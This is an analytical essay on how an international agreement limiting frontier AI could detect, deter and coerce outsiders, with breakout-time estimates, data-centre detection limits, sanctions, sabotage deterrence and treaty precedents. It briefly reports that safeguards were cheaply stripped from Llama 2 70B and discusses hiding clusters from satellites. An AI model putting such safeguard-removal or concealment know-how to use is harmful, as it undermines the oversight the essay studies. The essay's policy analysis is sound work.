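Some people think AI should eventually take over from humans. Richard Sutton, a leading computer scientist, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for this and not resist it. A 2022 manifesto for "effective accelerationism", an online movement in favour of faster AI development, said the movement had no particular allegiance to biological life. Holding such a view is not evidence that someone plans to break a law. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, set up a church devoted to a godhead based on AI. When he closed it, it had about $175,000 to give away, which was enough to buy five H100 chips.

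Apocalyptic belief is the hardest motive to deter. Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, preached that a world war was coming and that his followers would survive it. Fines and sanctions mean little to people who expect the world to end soon, so members of the agreement would have to keep such a group away from chips and stolen weights. The more people who can afford a dangerous model, the more likely it is that at least one of them holds such a belief.

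### Building a new model or using an old one

A group that wants to cause harm does not have to build a new model. It could use or modify a published one:

| Task | What it takes | Could a small group do it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Run a published model to help with an attack | A few chips and some technical skill | Yes |
| Remove a published model's safeguards | A few chips and one competent engineer | Yes |
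| Train a published model further, as DeepSeek did with V3 | 1,000 H100s for 40 days to five months | Only with millions of dollars and experienced staff |
| Develop a model with 10²⁵ FLOP | $50–250 million and up to 200 specialists | Only with a billionaire's money and rare skills |
| Pass the frontier | Billions of dollars and a very large data centre | No |

Removing safeguards has been cheap since at least 2023, when Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used one graphics chip and less than $200 to train Meta's Llama 2 70B model to stop refusing harmful requests. The cost of further training is less certain. Renting the chips for a gain like DeepSeek's would cost $1.5 million to $12 million, which Aum could have paid if it was anywhere near as rich as some estimates suggest.

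A published model might also have given Aum some of the skill it lacked by suggesting why an experiment was failing, but it could not have done the laboratory work or given an untrained person manual skill. This limit hardly matters for cyberattacks, because the model can do the work itself.

A small group could get a frontier model without building one if somebody stole the weights or a developer published them. It could also build one if a hostile government lent it a data centre. Otherwise it would have to wait for better algorithms to make training cheaper. If they cut the cost by two-thirds each year, renting the chips to match GPT-6 Astra would cost $10–20 million after four years, though few chips would be available to rent if members of the agreement enforced their limits.

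### Could AI agents replace the staff?

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could reduce the number of people a project needs. Suppose a frontier project takes 200 people, roughly the number of authors on DeepSeek-V3's paper, and agents do a share *a* of the work. The number of people still needed is:

**N = 200 × (1 − a)**

| Share of work done by agents | People needed |
|---|---|
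| None | 200 |
| Half | 100 |
| 90% | 20 |
| 95% | 10 |
| 99% | 2 |

If agents did half the work, the project would still be too large for most fringe groups. At 90%, it would need a team the size of Safe Superintelligence's, and it would come within reach of a group with as few scientists as Aum only at about 95%. The formula also understates the difficulty, because agents tend to take over the routine work first. The remaining people would have to cover every specialty that agents could not, so a team of ten might need to be better than the ten best people in a team of 200.

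Replacing engineers with AI agents could save a lot in wages. GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour to run in AISI's cyberattack test. Nobody has shown that an hour of an agent's work can replace an hour of an engineer's across a whole research project. If it could, agents could do the work of 180 people for about $4 million a year, less than some individual AI researchers earn.

Agents do not remove the need for chips. Anthropic's staff can use some of the best agents in the world, yet the company's spending on computing for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year, according to figures from Tom's Hardware. A small group would therefore gain most from agents if it already had a large cluster but lacked experienced people, which might be true of a rich individual who had bought chips.

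The group would also need access to good agents. Developers can monitor customers' requests and close accounts, but the scale of distillation through fake accounts shows that many users avoid detection. An open-weight model on the group's own chips would have no such supervision, but would be several months behind the best closed models. Even GPT-6.2 Astra, by OpenAI's own rating, is well short of replacing the specialists who keep a large training run going. On that evidence, agents can reduce the number of people a skilled team needs, but cannot yet enable a group of amateurs to do the same work.

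If that changes, a project will be easier to hide as well as to staff. MIRI's draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers, and a project of ten people has far fewer potential informants than one of 200. The smaller project would still need as many chips and as much electricity, so inspectors would have to rely more on detecting those.

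## How soon could each kind of outsider get there, and how much warning would there be?

Breakout time, the time from deciding to build a dangerous model to having one, depends on what the outsider wants to build. It is close to zero for a model that helps with cyberattacks, because anyone can already download one. Nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would take, so the table uses a target between that and a cyberattack model, one that would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods. This is slightly more than the 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP guessed for GPT-6 Astra. The chip counts are assumptions, and the times are illustrations, not forecasts.

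| Outsider | Starting chips (H100-equivalents) | Would it start from an open-weight model? | Main bottleneck | Time to reach 10²⁷ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 million at one site | No need | None | About a month | High |
| China | 200,000 | Its companies make the best ones | Enough good chips in one place | 6 to 18 months | Fair |
| Chip-rich middle power | 100,000 | Probably | Experienced staff | 1½ to 4 years | Low |
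| Relocated company | 20,000, or 250,000 if the host lends a large site | It would bring its own model | The host's chips | 6 months to 5 years | Very low |
| Billionaire | 10,000 | Very probably | Staff, and buying chips unnoticed | 3 to 10 years | Low |
| Open collective | 1,000 | Very probably | Chips | 5 years to many decades | Fair |
| Fringe group | 100 | Almost certainly | Chips and skill | 7 years to never | High that it could not do it soon |

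China's figure is a tenth of a rough estimate of its stock, and the middle power's is a little more than the Blackwell chips that Washington allowed G42 or Humain to buy. The billionaire would pay about $310 million for 10,000 H100s. The collective's 1,000 is a compromise between two figures for the network that trained Covenant-72B. Contributors had about 400 H100-equivalents working at a time, but Epoch AI estimated the network's effective speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which would take about 2,600 H100s at 35% of peak.

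Downloading a model saves an outsider only limited time. An outsider could use Kimi K2.5 to write code and training data, but training that model took less than 1% of 10²⁷ FLOP. An outsider aiming for that scale would still have nearly all of the computation to do, unless it wanted only one narrow skill.

### How the times come out of the formula

At 35% of its peak speed, an H100 does 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. For the middle power, the training-time formula gives:

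**T = 10²⁷ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 11 months**

At 15% of peak instead, China's run would go from five months to more than a year.

An outsider with few chips may finish sooner by starting later. Suppose a run would take D years with today's methods, and the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year. An outsider that waits t years before starting will finish after t + D / rᵗ years. The quickest plan is to wait until the run would take 1 / ln r years, which is 11 months if r is 3 and about two and a half years if r is 1.5. An outsider whose run is already shorter than that should start at once. Any other outsider will finish after:

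**T = (1 + ln(D × ln r)) / ln r**

The billionaire's run would take about nine years with today's methods. If r is 3, the formula gives (1 + ln 9.9) / 1.1, or three years, of which the billionaire would spend about two waiting and 11 months training. The next table applies this to all seven outsiders, under three assumptions about algorithmic progress after members stop:

| Outsider | 10²⁵ FLOP-equivalent | 10²⁷ if progress halts | 10²⁷ at 1.5× a year | 10²⁷ at 3× a year |
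|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 hours | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| China | 2 days | 5 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| Middle power | 3 days | 11 months | 11 months | 11 months |
| Relocated company with 20,000 chips | 17 days | 4.5 years | 4 years | 2.4 years |
| Billionaire | 1 month | 9 years | 5.7 years | 3 years |
| Open collective | 11 months | 90 years | 11 years | 5 years |
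| Fringe group | 3 to 9 years | 900 years | 17 years | 7 years |

These times cover only the waiting and the final run. The ranges in the first table also include moving, building, hiring and experiments. If the middle power had to run its experiments on the same 100,000 chips, and the experiments needed three times as much computation as the final run, the project would take more than three and a half years.

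The rate of algorithmic progress makes no difference to the outsiders with the most chips. If progress stopped completely, China would still need five months, whereas the billionaire would need six more years than at 3×. MIRI's proposed ban on research into better algorithms would therefore mainly delay small outsiders. The ban would work much better if China were in the agreement, because small outsiders depend on methods that others publish, and Chinese laboratories that kept publishing might hold the rate near 3×.

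The calculation assumes that nobody gets more chips. An outsider whose chip stock doubled every year while algorithms improved 1.5-fold would gain threefold a year in total, so its time would be close to the one in the last column. The times for the collective are probably too short, because they leave out the efficiency lost when a run's machines are far apart.

### What members could see

A large project involves buying chips, putting up a building, finding electricity, hiring people and then training the model. Each stage leaves different traces, and those from later stages are generally harder to see.

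Chip sales leave records that help researchers trace who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That million would be an upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, which is probably much smaller because the missing chips probably belong to many owners. However, knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is.

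Construction is the easiest stage to spot if the site is large. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In his sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller sites, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

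The need for cooling is a physical reason for a limit of about that size. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and 10,000 of them need cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, but a 10,000-chip data centre can fit into 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

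Electricity records can also help, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, so a steady load is only a reason to look closer. But a 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. Even if that is an undercount, an intelligence agency could check them one by one. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 megawatts, which is too many to check individually.

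Hiring is harder to follow from a distance, but every new employee could become an informant. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. How well they worked would depend on how many people knew about the project and how loyal those people were.

Members would find it hardest to recognise the training run itself. Heat and power use show that chips are busy but not what they are computing, and a data centre that answers customers' questions is busy too. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably tell training from other work by power consumption alone, even at a site they could enter. Baker and colleagues describe better methods, which use security features in the chips, devices that copy the traffic between chips, or sensors attached to the machines. Most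 of these are unfinished, and all need the owner's cooperation.

### What an outsider can hide

A holdout state can refuse entry to inspectors. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance, and they think only ordinary intelligence work, such as recruiting agents and intercepting communications, may succeed without the other side's cooperation. They say its effectiveness is unclear. Other governments would also find it hard to check the results, which matters if members have to agree before they act.

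The lack of access makes some stages harder to detect than others. A holdout can keep its electricity records secret, hire its own citizens quietly and conceal what its chips are doing, but it cannot easily hide chips that it bought openly from a member or keep satellites from seeing a very large building. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but do not rule it out. Drones and aircraft would give sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace to them.

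Training a large model would be legal in a state outside the agreement, so secrecy may not be the main problem. The Chinese and Emirati governments already announce their data centres. Members would know where most of the chips were but would have to guess what each government meant to do with them.

Satellites can reliably find a single site only if it has about 10,000 chips or more, so a careful billionaire in a member state would split 10,000 chips among ten buildings and link them with the methods that open collectives use. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that several detection methods used together make it highly unlikely that such an operation would stay secret. That seems plausible where members control the police, power companies and internet providers, but it would not apply to a network of sites inside a holdout state.

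An open collective already recruits in public, and using ordinary computers in place of the AI chips it lacks would make it even more conspicuous. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports an estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

### Would the warning be long enough?

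Warning time is the part of the breakout time that remains once members have noticed the project. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of a pause between rivals, also subtracts the time members need to put a response into effect. The remaining time can shrink even while the visible gap between the rivals' models stays the same, because the follower keeps installing chips it could later use to catch up. The paper explicitly assumes that a leader loses its strategic position if it is overtaken at the frontier frozen by the pause.

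For projects that need a new building, construction adds to the warning. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which considers how much notice a state should give before it leaves an agreement, gives 12 months as the fastest planned build of a gigawatt site, compared with xAI's four in Memphis. Adding those to the training times gives the warning that members would have in three cases:

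| Project | Members notice construction | Members notice the start of training | Members notice halfway through training |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, using chips it already has | Nothing to notice | 5 months | Under 3 months |
| Middle power with a new site | 15 to 23 months | 11 months | 5 to 6 months |
| Relocated company at a host's existing site with 250,000 H100-equivalents | Nothing to notice | 4 months | 2 months |

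A billionaire who waited two years for better algorithms would have a longer breakout time than the middle power but give about as much warning. He would have no reason to buy chips until near the end of the wait, so there would be nothing to see before then.

Sanctions usually take longer than most of these periods. The UN first imposed them over Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006. The European Union's embargo on Iranian oil took effect in July 2012, and Iran accepted interim limits on uranium enrichment almost 17 months later. Sanctions that worked as quickly as the oil embargo could stop the middle power only if members began them during construction. They would be too slow for the other two projects. Refusing to sell chips would not stop a run on chips already installed. Members could also use force, which is quicker but much more dangerous.

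The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year from having enough material for a bomb. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a similar approach for AI, with limits set so that the estimated breakout time is two to three years. It recommends this margin because the estimate could easily be wrong and institutions need at least a year to react, though it describes the one-year figure as arbitrary. On the times given here, China would fall well short of the two-to-three-year standard and a middle power might barely meet it.

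The post proposes lengthening breakout times by destroying the weights of the strongest closed models, including GPT-6, and by limiting chips more tightly. Destroying the weights could set outsiders back only as far as the best open-weight model. Tighter chip limits could set them back further. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout may be too quick if chips are allowed to exist. They think a country might need a decade or more to break out if members dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them. They wanted people to be able to keep using today's AI, so they did not propose this.

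### Forecasts that disagree

The longest published estimate comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped with some of the scenario's writing, the two governments would find 98.5% of existing chips. If one of them hid the remaining 1.5% and trained a military AI on them, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving their successors) and gain a decisive advantage.

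This looks very different from the times above. If the hidden share were 1.5% of today's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, the cheat would have 300,000 chips and could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under four months. The times differ because reaching 10²⁷ only means matching an existing model with known methods. Going on to an intelligence explosion would take years of new research, and a project with 1.5% of the world's chips could run far fewer experiments than today's leading companies.

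The disagreement is mostly about how much more capable than today's models an AI must be to be dangerous. A government that feared a hostile group building its own equivalent of GPT-6 Astra should plan on having only months, while one that feared only superintelligence might have years. The estimate of a decade is also uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* calls the project's modelling of covert projects a best guess and says members of the team had different intuitions about it.

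Others expect progress to speed up near the end. The LessWrong post argues that each new model helps to build the next, so going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous model takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. It suggests that AI could be fully improving itself within one to two years at current rates. If this is right, a formula with a constant r will overestimate how long the final part takes, at least for outsiders with enough chips to run many copies of the model.

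Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a similar worry about the agreement's own members. Under Plan A, members would keep building large data centres for permitted uses. If one of them broke the agreement, it could switch all of those chips to AI research at once, and the intelligence explosion would be faster than if the chips had never existed. Plan A would have each country keep its data centres where the other could destroy them, which works only if the other country detects a violation quickly. A member that withdrew and kept its chips would pose the same danger.

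## What can members do about those who stay outside?

Members could offer outsiders something for joining, make staying out expensive, or stop a dangerous project by sabotage or force. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues contains the fullest published list of penalties. Under its Article XII, members should normally try trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before they turn to cyberattacks, the seizure of chips or military strikes. The table adds the inducements and import bans that MIRI proposes alongside it:

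| Measure | Whom it could move | Main cost to members |
|---|---|---|
| Access to supervised chips and safe applications | States with few chips of their own | Some chips, which a host might seize |
| Help with the cost of inspection | Small and poor states | Money |
| Ban on AI services from outside | Companies that need customers | Weaker or dearer AI for their own users |
| Sanctions | States that trade heavily with members | Lost trade, perhaps for years |
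| Cyberattack | Projects that depend on one network | Retaliation, and attack tools that others can copy |
| Seizure or destruction of chips | States without nuclear weapons | Deaths and possibly war |

### What members could offer

A country that joined would give up the right to train a frontier model and let inspectors monitor all its large clusters. MIRI suggests that members in return offer it time on their chips for socially useful work. Reserving 1,000 H100-equivalents for each of 100 countries would take only about 0.5% of the world's stock, and those chips would be worth roughly $3 billion at MIRI's 2025 price.

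The location of those chips would matter, because a government that expelled the inspectors could use 1,000 chips on its own territory to finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 33 days. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Members could prevent similar misuse by keeping the chips on their own territory and offering remote access, but countries might hesitate to rely on a service that members could switch off.

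Better hardware might ease that fear. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a sealed processor, attached to an AI chip, that could prove what the chip had done or block forbidden work. Two rival blocs could each supply a processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors disagreed. A country in neither bloc could trust the device as long as it believed that the blocs would not collude. That might be hard to believe if the United States and China ran the agreement together.

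Small countries would also need help with compliance, because inspection and intelligence work cost them more relative to their economies. MIRI expects the United States and China to pay for much of the early monitoring. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the agreement, would fund the inspectors through contributions scaled like UN dues. The International Atomic Energy Agency's regular budget is roughly €400 million a year, about the price of 15,000 H100s, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

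None of this would tempt a government that wanted superintelligence for military advantage. It would also do little for the Gulf states, which already have large clusters, although a guarantee of future chip deliveries might tempt them.

### Trade bans and sanctions

A ban on AI services from outside would protect members' companies. MIRI worries that developers in non-member countries would undercut them by spending less on safety, and that companies that lost business would lobby their governments against joining. The ozone treaty used trade restrictions against non-members for a similar reason. Members would lose little from the ban at first, while their own models were the best. If members stopped training models and outsiders did not, foreign services would improve every year and members would be more tempted to use them.

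An import ban also wouldn't stop people from downloading published weights. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over privacy concerns, but anyone there could still download the model. A ban therefore puts pressure on a company that sells access to a closed model, but almost none on an open collective or a government-funded project.

Sanctions reach further because they can cut a whole economy off from trade and banking. The earlier version of the agreement would deny AI chips and also require authorisation for sales of any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better. That includes the processors in phones and laptops, so a strict regulator could do great damage to a holdout's economy. Members would lose those sales, and sanctions on a Gulf state could raise the price of oil for everyone.

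The record of sanctions is mixed. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues studied cases since the First World War and judged sanctions at least partly successful about a third of the time. That may understate their value, because the count leaves out many governments that gave way when sanctions were only threatened. North Korea is the worst precedent. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions within days, but North Korea has tested five more weapons since. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored those sanctions.

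Sanctions are also slow, so they would work best if they began before a project had enough chips.

### Sabotage and force under the draft agreement

Article XII lets a member act alone if it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits or is about to start. In an emergency, the member could skip the milder steps. It would have to keep the action proportionate and limit harm to civilians where practical, and it could not use it to seize territory or change a government. It would also publish its targets and the conditions for stopping. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met these rules.

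The Executive Council would review each action, usually after it had begun. Because the council would start with only the United States and China and decide by unanimity, either could presumably block a finding against itself. In the earlier version, a council of 15 members could have condemned an action by majority vote.

Leaving the agreement would not free a state from these measures. Under Article XV, a withdrawing state must give up its large clusters and chip-making machines or permanently disable them, and other members could still attack it if there were credible evidence that it was working on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule is hard to enforce, and cite North Korea as an example. They suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters to let either side permanently shut down the other's chips.

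Those switches might be the only realistic way to stop one of the two leading powers. Eight of the possible holdouts in the earlier sections have nuclear weapons: the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, India, Israel and North Korea. An air strike on any of their data centres would risk nuclear war. Members could use force against a Gulf state at lower risk, but most Gulf governments depend on American protection, and Washington could threaten to withdraw it instead.

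### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could restrain the leading powers without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes this idea as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because neither would survive the retaliation.

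"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a government whose rival was close to superintelligence would fear being dominated by the rival, or a disaster if the rival lost control of the system. The government would therefore sabotage the project, starting with covert action and cyberattacks and moving on to missile strikes if those failed. A rival that expected this would not start the project in the first place.

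Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps and estimates the odds of each, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

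Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are personal judgements, but they show how a conclusion can be unlikely even if each step in the argument is more likely than not.

The most common criticism of deterrence by sabotage is that nobody could agree when to strike. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that this would leave very little time to react, and that a developer could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. A foreign government would also have to learn about those steps by spying, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues is harder than the strategy assumes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but MIRI points out that the threat is hard to make credible without the information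 that inspections would provide.

Delaney offers a partial answer. Russia is more careful because it does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do for NATO to shoot it down.

The other main criticism is that sabotage delays a project without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, and if someone corrupts the model they can return to an earlier saved copy. MIRI reports that in war games about AI, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both kept advancing, though more slowly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, the threat of missile strikes would be the only way left to restrain them, which would be dangerously unstable.

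*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that mutual sabotage can be stable only if each side can see and disrupt what the other is doing. An agreement would make both easier. MIRI recommends putting the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which inspectors and satellites can observe. Members would still have to decide whether a large data centre in a holdout state justified an attack.

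A later proposal would extend the scheme to many states. An international body would hold most of the chips used for frontier AI in a few secure sites, and every participating state would have some means of halting dangerous work there. Countries such as Britain and France could announce in advance what would make them intervene. Weaker states would have a reason to take part, since they would share the power to enforce the rules. But the more governments that can shut down a project, the more likely it is that one of them will do so by mistake or for its own advantage.

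### Projects without a single site

Deterrence requires someone to threaten and something to attack. If a company moved to a state outside the agreement, members would have both, because the company's chips would sit in the host state's data centres. Threatening the host would probably work better than threatening the company's founders, because the host has a whole country to protect.

An open collective is a much worse target for a military strike. The 330 nodes that trained Pluralis-8B were mostly consumer graphics cards, and no government would bomb private homes to destroy them. Members would do better to disrupt the network and arrest the contributors they can reach. Police would also deal with a rich individual in a member state. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that rogue groups are a different problem from rival governments, and rely mainly on keeping advanced chips and model weights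 away from such groups.

Once any of these outsiders had finished training a model, destroying the outsider's computers would achieve much less, because copies of the weights could be stored anywhere.

### What force achieved in Iran

Iran's nuclear programme has been sabotaged more than any other, and experts still disagree about how much the attacks delayed it. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli project, made centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds. Iran removed about 1,000 of them in late 2009 and early 2010. MIRI estimates that the worm damaged about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In June 2025 Israel bombed several nuclear sites, and nine days later the United States struck Natanz, Isfahan and the underground plant at Fordow.

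| Attack | Estimated delay | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | 18 months to two years | American officials, in 2012 press reports |
| Stuxnet | Little or none | Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher, in 2013 |
| June 2025 strikes | A few months | Leaked early assessment by US military intelligence |
| June 2025 strikes | Some enrichment possible within months | Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency |
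| June 2025 strikes | One to two years | The Pentagon, in July 2025 |

The governments behind the attacks had a motive to give high estimates. Barzashka based hers on inspectors' reports, which showed that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium kept growing while Stuxnet was active.

Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Afterwards inspectors could not confirm where it was, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with them. The strikes destroyed equipment but left other governments knowing less about what remained. They did not settle the dispute either, since a new conflict involving Iran began in February 2026.

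AI chips differ from centrifuges in a way that favours the attacker. Iran can build its own centrifuges, but few countries can make advanced chips. If members also refused to sell replacements, an outsider would have to train with whatever survived. For a strike that comes before training starts, dividing the run's length by the surviving share of chips gives the new length:

| Share of chips destroyed | China's run of 10²⁷ FLOP | Middle power's run of 10²⁷ FLOP |
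|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | 11 months |
| 11%, as with Stuxnet | 5.6 months | 12.4 months |
| Half | 10 months | 22 months |
| 90% | More than 4 years | About 9 years |

An attack as limited as Stuxnet would cause a delay of only a few weeks. Destroying nearly everything would delay a middle power by years, but not China. At its expected 2026 output, Huawei could replace 180,000 H100-equivalents in under three months, or in about 18 months if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

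Data centres are also easier to hit than Fordow, which Iran built inside a mountain. But members would own most of the world's data centres, and a state that they bombed could strike back at those. The March 2026 attacks on Amazon's sites in the UAE illustrate the risk.

### Would it be legal?

Members can legally offer inducements to outsiders, and governments are mostly free to stop trading with each other. World Trade Organization rules limit import bans but make exceptions for national security, and governments disagree about how broad those exceptions are.

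Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack that is clearly about to happen, but far fewer accept force against a danger that might appear later. The draft agreement claims that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence. That would stretch the usual reading of Article 51 a long way, because a half-finished training run is not an armed attack.

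States have rejected a similar argument before. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council condemned the strike unanimously, with the United States voting in favour. Cyberattacks that cause physical damage raise the same problem. The *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 guide by international lawyers to the law on cyber operations, classifies Stuxnet as a use of force.

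Members could not make a strike on a non-member lawful by writing permission into their own treaty. The non-member would not have consented to it, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives the Charter priority over any other agreement. A promise not to treat such a strike as aggression would bind only the members.

The UN Security Council could act against those who stay outside. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it can declare a threat to peace, order sanctions that bind every UN member and authorise force. This takes nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. An agreement between the United States and China would remove the most likely vetoes, but Russia could still use its veto to protect itself or an ally.

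Resolution 1540 is a possible model for how the UN Security Council might deal with companies and open-source groups outside an agreement. The council passed it unanimously in April 2004, 12 weeks after Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology. Under the resolution, every state must outlaw attempts by non-state groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must control the related materials at its borders. This applies even to states that never signed the weapons treaties.

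A similar resolution on AI could require every country to ban private training runs above a threshold and to license large clusters. Most permissive jurisdictions, including those in holdout states, would then have these rules on paper. But the resolution would not limit what governments did themselves, and a weak or unwilling government could pass the law and not enforce it. The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 reviews reports from states and arranges help for them, but has no power to punish.

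### Would coercion drive states away?

Threats to sabotage superintelligence projects would come from the countries with the most chips and the best models. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticise such threats as "unilateral and coercive". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the great powers rely instead on mutual restraint, assurances to each other and societies that can withstand shocks.

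Threats meant to keep a government from having a weapon can also convince it that it needs one. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and NATO bombed the country in 2011 during the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that the disarmament deal had been a trick to leave Libya defenceless. A government that watched members bomb a data centre might likewise decide that it needs advanced AI to protect itself, and hide its chips more carefully.

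Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the coercion begins with the state that seeks total dominance, and that threatening its project is a form of self-defence. This argument is good when the target is a superpower racing for superintelligence. It is weaker when the target is a country like France or India that trained a large model to avoid depending on American or Chinese ones, and that would be breaking a limit it had never accepted.

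Scher and colleagues defend writing the threat of force into the agreement. They argue that states would use force anyway if they were frightened enough, and that explicit rules make abuse less likely. This argument is more persuasive if someone other than the attacker applies the rules. Adding France, Britain and Russia to the Executive Council would give them a say, and might also win their votes in the Security Council. But if the council's decisions still had to be unanimous, each new member could block action against a friendly holdout. The earlier version avoided this by letting a majority decide, but the United States and China would probably find that harder to accept.

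## Have other treaties survived countries that stayed out?

Members of earlier treaties have seldom attacked the countries that stayed outside. Mostly they have lived alongside them, sometimes for decades, and four treaties show how that affected the members' own restraint:

| Treaty | In force since | Members | Outside now | Members that left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1970 | 191 by the UN's count | India, Pakistan, Israel, South Sudan | North Korea |
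| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1989 | 198 | None | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 193 | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan | None |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1999 | 162 | 35 states, including China, India, Russia and the United States | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Poland |

### Nuclear weapons

The NPT lets the five countries that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep them. Every other member promises never to acquire any and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a review of the evidence by CSIS, an American think tank. Nine have it today. *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (Bleek,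 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored acquiring nuclear weapons, 17 that started weapons programmes and ten that succeeded. The tenth is South Africa, which dismantled its weapons before joining the treaty in 1991.

The other four that built weapons outside the treaty took a long time. The starting dates below are approximate, because governments rarely announce such decisions:

| Country | Began work towards a weapon | First test | Years between |
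|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1964 | May 1974 | About 10 |
| Pakistan | January 1972 | May 1998 | 26 |
| Israel | Late 1950s | None acknowledged, but probably armed by 1967 | About 10 to a first weapon |
| North Korea | Around 1980 | October 2006 | About 26, but under four after leaving the treaty |

Pakistan could probably have built a weapon by the late 1980s, and tested only after India tested again in 1998.

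Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty responded to India's first nuclear test by forming a group of nuclear suppliers that restricted exports. Their later reactions were weaker. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in 1998 but waived nearly all of them by the end of the year. In 2008, the suppliers exempted India from their main rule. No member left the treaty because of India, Pakistan or Israel.

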